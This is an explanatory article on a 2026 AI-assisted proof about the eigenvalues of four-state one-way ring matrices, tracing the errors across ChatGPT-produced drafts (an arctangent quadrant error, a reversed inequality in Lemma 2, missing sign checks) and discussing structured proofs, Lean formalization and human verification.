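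For the eigenvalue 0.3 + 0.4i and a weight of 0.7, the arrow is −0.4 + 0.4i. Its angle is 135°, but the arctangent of −1 is −45°. Such an error violates the condition on the sum. In the matrix constructed earlier for this eigenvalue, three arrows have an angle of 71.1° and one has an angle of 146.6°, for a total of 360°. The arctangent turns 146.6° into −33.4°, which reduces the total to 180°. That would make the product of the four factors negative, but the product equals t₁t₂t₃t₄, which is positive.

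Versions C and D use the formula to show that the angle decreases steadily as t grows, but the formula, read literally, contradicts this. For 0.3 + 0.4i, the angle it gives starts near −29.7°, falls towards −90°, jumps to 90° where the arrow is vertical, and then falls to 53.1°.

The formula t = b cot u + 1 − a avoids the problem, because the cotangent is continuous at 90°, where it equals 0, and no quadrant has to be chosen. All four drafts already contain this formula and use it in later calculations, so the repair is to delete the arctangent.

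According to Verbeken and colleagues, the review of Version A in Transcript 3 listed the quadrant problem, and a fresh session confirmed it in Transcript 6. They also count its detection among the human contributions, so it is unclear who found it first. But the printed Version A does not contain the error. It defines u as the argument of z + t, which is the correct angle, and uses the arctangent only for M, where it handles the quadrant correctly. The faulty formula first appears in Version C, to justify a claim that Versions A and B left unproved.

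### The reversed inequality in Lemma 2

Lemma 2 lets one angle, u₄, approach M and divides the rest of the 360° equally among the other three. These three angles must also stay below M. Version A argues that

u₁ ≤ (360° − M)/3 ≤ M

The second inequality is correct because M is at least 90°. The first is reversed, because u₁ = (360° − u₄)/3 and u₄ is less than M, which makes u₁ greater than (360° − M)/3.

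Suppose that M = 91° and u₄ = 80°. Then u₁ = 280°/3 ≈ 93.3°, which is above M. The number 0.95 + 2.86i has this M, and its m is about 71.7°. It satisfies the lemma's hypothesis because 3m + M is about 306°. The value 80° is allowed for u₄, but the other three angles are not allowed, so the quadruple does not belong to P.

The repair is to take u₄ closer to M, above 360° − 3M. For M = 91°, this means u₄ > 87°. At u₄ = 88°, u₁ is about 90.7°. The suitable values of u₄ form an interval of width 4M − 360° just below M. The interval shrinks as M approaches 90° but never disappears, and the lemma needs only values of u₄ near M. Verbeken and colleagues call this patch "local feasibility by continuity".

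The failure cannot occur for a possible eigenvalue. The proof has already shown that a + b ≤ 1, so b ≤ 1 − a. The arrow from 1 to λ therefore makes an angle of at most 45° with the leftward direction, and M is at least 135°. Since u₄ is positive, u₁ is less than 360°/3 = 120°, which is below M. The counterexample 0.95 + 2.86i has a length of about 3 and lies far outside the region.

Verbeken and colleagues call this the first "correctness-critical" bug. The label fits the lemma's proof, which was invalid as written. But the lemma itself was true, and Version A uses it only for interior points, where a + b < 1 and the construction always works.

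Version D introduces another false reason for u₁ < M, namely that u₄ > m gives u₁ < (360° − m)/3, and that (360° − m)/3 < M. For 0.95 + 2.86i, (360° − m)/3 is about 96.1°, again above 91°. This error is also harmless, both because M is at least 135° where the lemma matters and because the proof takes u₄ close to M.

The May paper includes the repaired lemma but no longer uses it. Its ray argument covers the interior points, and its proof that G ≥ 0 for every eigenvalue relies on Lemma 4 instead.

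### The missing conditions in Lemma 4

In Transcript 5, ChatGPT reviewed the researchers' expanded proof of Lemma 4. Its task was to look for silent errors in signs and angles without changing the structure. It confirmed the main argument and raised three points.

**The range of a.** The discriminant (1 − 6a)(1 + 2a) is non-negative for every a between −1/2 and 1/6, so the proof must also use a ≥ 0 to conclude that a lies between 0 and 1/6. Later steps depend on a ≥ 0 too. The next step of the lemma needs b² > 3a², which can fail when a is negative. At −0.420 + 0.606i, for example, G is 0, but b² ≈ 0.367 and 3a² ≈ 0.529. The lemma already assumes a ≥ 0, so the repair is only to cite that assumption where it is needed.

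The review correctly gave the upper limit as a ≤ 1/6, but every draft has a < 1/6. Version D argues that G is positive for all b when a ≥ 1/6, although G is 0 at the rightmost point of the left boundary, where a = 1/6. Lemma 4 still holds at that point, because 3m + M is about 366.1°.

The proof replaces 3m + M > 360° with tan 3m > b/(1 − a). Because the tangent repeats every 180°, this is valid only if 3m lies in the right interval. At 0.6 + 0.2i, for example, the tangent inequality holds, since tan 3m is about 1.44 and b/(1 − a) is 0.5, but 3m + M is only about 208.7°. The proof must therefore establish m > 60° first.

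The lemma squares two inequalities, whose left sides are 1 − 2a − 8a² and 1 − 6a + 16a³. Squaring is safe only if both are non-negative. The first becomes negative for a above 1/4, not far beyond the lemma's range, and the second is positive throughout that range. Omitting these checks therefore caused no error, but a reader would have to do them to know this.

The researchers added these conditions and adopted a fixed order for the algebra: check the signs, transform the expression, then square or cross-multiply. They report that this made it possible to check the lemma one step at a time and kept later rewrites from dropping the conditions.

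### Compressed algebra

For Lemma 4, Version C omits the calculation and gives only the words "algebraic expansion shows" and the result. Mathematicians often leave out routine calculations, but this one should be shown because the two roots that the lemma compares are so close.

Versions A and B give more, but their remainders do not match their instructions. To show that b² > 3a², they compare

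1/2 − a − 4a² with (1/2)√((1 − 6a)(1 + 2a))

and give the difference of the squares as 32a³(1 + 2a). For these expressions it is actually 8a³(1 + 2a). The printed value is correct only if one doubles both sides before squaring.

The same factor of four is missing from the comparison of the roots. The instruction in both versions is to multiply by 1 − 4a and square, which leaves a difference of 64a⁶. The printed value, 256a⁶, requires multiplying by 2(1 − 4a) before squaring. Both differences are positive with or without the extra factor, so the conclusions stand.

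Version D includes both expansions and the factorization of |λ|⁶ − N in full. This makes the proof much longer, but a reader can check each line with school algebra or a computer algebra system.

### Proofs in numbered steps

The researchers often asked ChatGPT for proofs in Lamport's style, to show which steps depend on which. In *How to Write a 21st Century Proof*, Lamport (2011) explains that readers of ordinary prose proofs often cannot tell whether a sentence makes a new claim or justifies an old one, or which earlier facts it uses.

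In Lamport's style, each numbered step has its own proof, which is split into further numbered steps if it needs more detail. The last step, marked Q.E.D., shows why the goal follows. On the page for his earlier article *How to Write a Proof*, he recalls that he turned to this structure after losing track of what he had and had not proved.

Lamport demonstrates the style on a four-sentence proof from Michael Spivak's textbook *Calculus*, which shows that a function with a positive derivative is increasing. When he numbers the steps, he finds no explanation of why the last line establishes the result. He then looks for the reason behind each step and finds that the mean value theorem is applied without noting that the function must be continuous. The result is true despite these gaps, as it was with the errors in the ChatGPT drafts.

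In this style, the repaired Lemma 2 could look like this:

```
Assume m < M, M > 90° and 3m + M ≤ 360°.
Prove that Ψ has no upper limit on P.

1. (360° − M)/3 is at least m and less than M.
   Proof: The lower bound follows from 3m + M ≤ 360°.
          The upper bound follows from M > 90°.

2. If u₄ is below M and close enough to it, then
   u₁ = u₂ = u₃ = (360° − u₄)/3 and u₄ form a quadruple in P.

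   2.1. u₁ ≥ m
        Proof: u₄ < M gives u₁ > (360° − M)/3. Apply step 1.

   2.2. u₁ < M
        Proof: This holds if u₄ > 360° − 3M.
               Since M > 90°, 360° − 3M is less than M.

   2.3. Q.E.D.
        Proof: By 2.1, 2.2 and m < M. The sum is 360°.

3. As u₄ approaches M, F(u₄) grows without limit
   and F(u₁) stays bounded.
   Proof: t(u₄) approaches 0. By step 1, u₁ approaches
          an angle at which F is finite.

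4. Q.E.D.
   Proof: By steps 2 and 3.
```

The original error would be hard to miss here, because Version A's reason for 2.2, u₁ ≤ (360° − M)/3, would appear directly below the opposite inequality in 2.1.

The format does not guarantee that anyone notices an error, though. Version D, the draft that ChatGPT rewrote in Lamport's style, contains the new false reason for u₁ < M. Lamport warns that structure only makes it possible to avoid errors and that "hard work is needed to make it probable".

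### The printed drafts

The printed texts of the drafts only partly fit the steady progression that Verbeken and colleagues describe. In their account, Version A had the right structure but several gaps, Version B documents the repair of Lemma 2, Version C is the first to meet all the critical obligations, and Version D mainly makes the proof easier to check.

| Step | A | B | C | D | May paper |
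|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula for the angle of z + t | correct | correct | arctangent | arctangent | arctangent |
| Reason for u₁ < M in Lemma 2 | false | false | u₄ near M | new false reason | u₄ near M |
| Interval for the tangent in Lemma 4 | given | given | missing | given | missing |
| Sign checks before squaring | missing | missing | missing | given | missing |
| Comparison of the roots | remainder only | remainder only | asserted | written out | partly written out |
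| The case a = 1/6 | left out | left out | left out | left out | left out |

Version B repeats the faulty line of Lemma 2 word for word. It differs from Version A mainly in its cross-references. Version A refers to a "Lemma 6.2" and a "Lemma 7.1", which don't exist in its numbering, and Version B corrects these references.

Version C contains the repair, but its proof of Lemma 4 is only a sketch, which does not fit the claim that it meets every obligation. The printed text may be a shortened copy. Its formula numbers in that part jump from 11.1 to 11.25 and then to 11.39, and Lemmas 2 and 3 are described as "proved in full" although their proofs are only a few lines each. A longer Version C could well have contained the missing steps. Similarly, the printed Version A may be a cleaned-up copy of the text that ChatGPT reviewed in Transcript 3, which would explain why the printed version lacks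 the arctangent error.

The printed proof did not improve with every version. Version C dropped the interval for the tangent, which Versions A and B had given, and Version D restored it. The arctangent formula appeared along with extra detail. The researchers kept the versions to catch errors like these, and they caught some of them.

### What remained in the May paper

Vagenende and colleagues correctly define u as the argument of z + t, but then wrongly state that it equals arctan(b/(a − 1 + t)) and use this formula to show that u decreases as t grows. u does decrease, and the cotangent formula, which they also give, proves it in one line. All their later calculations use the cotangent, so the error has no consequences.

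They claim that F is strictly convex between 0 and 180°, as all four drafts did, but this interval is too wide. For 0.3 + 0.4i and an angle of 160°, t would be about −0.40, so the logarithm of t in the definition of F would not exist. The error is easy to overlook because the formula for the second derivative contains t only as a square and so stays positive beyond M. It does not affect the proof, which uses convexity only for angles below M.

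The paper also omits the sign checks before squaring and the interval for the tangent. Version D had included both, and they were among the conditions the researchers had worked hardest to make explicit. The proof is still correct, since b² > 3a² fixes the interval and each sign check takes one line, but readers have to supply these steps themselves.

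## What the checking establishes

Verbeken, Vagenende and Guerry, three of the proof's authors, were the first to check it once it was finished. They reviewed and validated it, according to the contribution statement in Verbeken and colleagues' paper. Vagenende and Guerry had not built the proof, but they work in the same laboratory as Verbeken, who had.

### Publication history

The contribution statement dates from 21 February 2026, when the researchers published the paper about the process and promised the full proof soon. The self-contained proof followed on 7 May. Its introduction mentions the language model "only as a disclosure" and refers readers to the February paper for details. Between the two papers, the researchers replaced the continuity argument for the interior points with one using the ray from 1, so the February statement may not cover that part.

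No journal version seems to have appeared by early December. In September, Verbeken and Ginis still cited the proof as a preprint, although they gave journal pages for the group's earlier paper on monotone matrices. A journal may be reviewing the proof, but there is no public sign that a referee outside the group has approved it.

### What human readers can guarantee

A conventional proof is meant to convince a reader who follows every step and looks for objections. Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician at the Université du Québec à Montréal, discusses this in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He takes up the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes's account of deduction as a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic who accepts nothing unless compelled to.

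The VUB researchers played the sceptic towards ChatGPT and asked fresh sessions of the model to do the same. This caught the errors that could have invalidated the proof. But few sceptics closely check a claim that is obviously true. The angle u plainly decreases as t grows, and no reader noticed that the arctangent formula given as the reason was false, so it appeared in the May paper. The researchers' reading is therefore good evidence that the theorem is true, but weaker evidence that each line of the paper is correct.

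The proof is short and uses algebra, derivatives and two standard inequalities, so someone with undergraduate mathematics can repeat the whole check.

### What Lean would add

Lean is a proof assistant, a program in which people write a theorem and its proof in a formal language. A small core program, the kernel, then checks that every step follows from the rules of logic, including steps that look obvious.

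The arctangent formula would not pass, because it is false for self-loop weights above a. The May paper's claim that F is strictly convex between 0 and 180° would also fail. Lean's mathematics library, Mathlib, defines log x as log|x| for negative x, so F would be defined beyond M. But F would rise to infinity on both sides of M, which a convex function cannot do inside an interval.

A Lean certificate covers only the statement typed into Lean. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) illustrates this with a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem about all natural numbers. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample.

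The same slip is possible here. Conjecture 20 has strict inequalities because its weights are positive. If someone stated those inequalities in Lean for weights that may be 0, i would be a counterexample, since G(0,1) = 0 and i is an eigenvalue when all the weights are 0. Allowing weights of 1 is less of a concern, because Verbeken and Ginis prove that it adds no new eigenvalues for a ring of four.

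Otherwise the statement would be easy to check, because it involves only a 4×4 matrix, its eigenvalues and a polynomial. By comparison, a recent Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib, according to Xena.

### Which steps suit a machine

Verbeken and colleagues did not try to formalize the proof. Formalizing it would have meant encoding the optimization over angles, the convexity and majorization steps and the long inequalities, which they considered beyond the scope of a case study. It would also have produced a script for a machine rather than a proof for readers. They add that proof assistants can also have errors, since researchers have found bugs in their kernels.

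One proposal would mechanize only the slowest part of the checking. Language models would suggest repairs, while computer algebra systems and certified inequality checkers would validate the expansions and the conditions on signs and ranges. People would concentrate on conceptual choices and boundary cases.

A computer algebra system can confirm the factorization |λ|⁶ − N = |λ − 1|²·G by expanding both sides, and Lean has a single command, `ring`, for such identities. Exact arithmetic at 28 points would also be enough. Both sides have degree at most 6 in a and at most 3 in b², so they agree everywhere if they agree at every combination of seven values of a and four values of b². The earlier check at 0.1 + 0.5i could serve as one of these points.

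The comparison of the roots in Lemma 4 rests on an identity in one variable:

(1 − 6a + 16a³)² − (1 − 4a)²(1 + 2a)(1 − 6a) = 256a⁶

Here seven values of a are enough. At a = 1, for example, the left side is 121 + 135 = 256.

Expanding an expression does not show that squaring was allowed, so an inequality checker should test the whole claim that if 0 < a ≤ 1/6 and G ≤ 0, then b² > 3a² and N > 0. Without the condition a > 0, the check would fail.

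Computer algebra alone would probably have missed the errors that remain in the May paper. It would confirm the formula for F″, which is correct, but not check the interval on which F exists. It would also confirm that tan u = b/(a − 1 + t), the correct equation from which the faulty arctangent formula is derived. The proposal would have saved the researchers time on algebra, but someone would still have had to check where each formula applies.

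The convexity argument needs a proof assistant, because it concerns angles, limits and all the quadruples in P at once. Mathlib already contains Jensen's inequality, and Verbeken and Ginis's chord argument for the maximum uses only the definition of convexity, so neither end of the range should be hard to formalize. The left boundary would probably be harder, because the May paper relies on continuity there. The direct argument in Versions A and B would be easier to formalize.

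In principle, a computer could settle the four-state theorem without any of these ideas. The product equation amounts to two polynomial equations in a, b and the four numbers tₖ, and the theorem states for which a and b they have a solution with every tₖ in (0, 1]. Alfred Tarski found an algorithm that decides every statement of this form about real numbers. The known methods become extremely slow as variables are added, and six may already be too many here. They also handle only one ring size at a time, so they could not prove a theorem about all sizes.

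### The theorem for rings of every size

The strongest later support for the four-state theorem comes from Verbeken and Ginis's theorem for one-way rings of any size n. Their paper appeared in June 2026, and they revised it in September. The mechanism is the same as in the four-state proof, but they use the angles m and M themselves as coordinates for λ:

λ = (sin M / sin(M − m)) · (cos m + i sin m)

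If M stays fixed and m changes, λ moves along a ray from 1. On each ray that meets the region, the eigenvalues fill a segment starting at 1, so the largest allowed m for each M describes the whole non-real region.

In a ring of n states, the n angles can add up to k full turns, where k is any whole number from 1 up to but not including n/2. For each k, let

θₖ = 360°·k/n
φₖ = 90° + 180°·k/n

The number ωₖ of length 1 and angle θₖ is an nth root of 1, and φₖ is the direction from 1 to ωₖ. To test a point λ in the upper half-plane, take the largest k for which φₖ ≤ M. If there is none, λ is not an eigenvalue. Otherwise, it is an eigenvalue of some n-state ring exactly when m ≤ θₖ and at least one of these conditions holds:

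- M ≤ 360°·k − (n − 1)m
- the imaginary part of (λⁿ − 1) times the conjugate of (λⁿ⁻¹ − 1) is at least 0

The real eigenvalues fill the interval from −1 to 1 if n is even, and the interval from 0 to 1, excluding 0, if n is odd.

For n = 4, k can only be 1, so θ₁ is 90° and φ₁ is 135°. The condition m ≤ 90° means a ≥ 0, and M ≥ 135° means a + b ≤ 1. The first alternative is the case where Ψ has no upper limit, and the second is G ≥ 0.

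The theorem also locates the alternating segments and arcs of the upper boundary. The first segment runs from 1 to ω₁. From there the boundary follows an arc, along which the eigenvalue moves towards 0 as the single self-loop weight grows. Where this arc meets the line from 1 to ω₂, the boundary turns outwards along that line to ω₂, where the next arc begins. The rest of the first arc lies inside the region, because eigenvectors that make two full turns cover the points around it. The pattern repeats until the last arc, which continues to 0.

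With five states, the corners are

1 → 0.309 + 0.951i → 0.217 + 0.254i → −0.809 + 0.588i → 0

The first arc, from the second corner to the third, ends at a self-loop weight of about 0.990.

The general proof also repairs weak points of the May paper. It uses the cotangent for the angles, claims convexity only below M, and proves that the ray from 1 reaches the boundary. It also avoids Lemma 4. For n = 4, it allows every M ≥ 135° when m ≤ 60°. For larger m, it requires λ to be at least as far from 0 as the point on the curve at the same angle. The polar form of G shows that G ≥ 0 under exactly these conditions, so there is no need to compare roots that differ by a tiny margin.

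For three states, Verbeken and Ginis derive the smallest possible rate limit for a given oscillation in two ways, and the results agree. The first derivation uses the general theorem, and the second only compares the coefficients of a cubic polynomial.

This is not fully independent confirmation. Verbeken is an author of both proofs, the second paper is also a preprint, and both proofs use the same angles and the same convex function. The second paper declares the use of ChatGPT 5.5 for organizing the proof and ChatGPT 6 Astra for rewriting, and states that the authors reviewed the mathematics themselves. A mistake in the shared part would affect both proofs, but that part consists mainly of Lemma 1 and the second derivative of F, which are among the easiest steps to check by hand.

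### Is verification the bottleneck?

When VUB announced the result, co-author Andres Algaba said that candidate proofs could now come much faster and that "the bottleneck then becomes human verification", though he expected language models to help with verification too. OpenAI's experience in February 2026 illustrates the bottleneck. On 14 February, it posted attempts at all ten problems of First Proof, a test of AI on research-level mathematics. It initially believed that its attempt at problem 2 was likely correct. Six days later, in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), it judged the attempt incorrect based on the organizers' commentary and outside analysis. It thought that at least five of the others had a high chance of being correct, and several were still under review.

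By autumn, Lean was being used for much of the line-by-line checking. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code by Xena's count. Three papers have since been retracted because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. People still have to read the formal statements, though, because in about 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. A proof by Anthropic models of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, followed on 20 November in 17.4 million lines of Lean. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, observed that no AI result with a Lean certificate had yet needed a retraction, while several without one had. He expects mathematicians to need years to work out the ideas for themselves, so understanding a proof now takes longer than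 establishing that it is correct.

By contrast, people can understand the 4-cycle proof, but no Lean version seems to exist. Anthropic has also formalized a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, in 13 million lines. Formalizing the 4-cycle theorem would probably be a small job compared with that, and the engineering effort that deterred the VUB researchers in February is no longer much of an obstacle.
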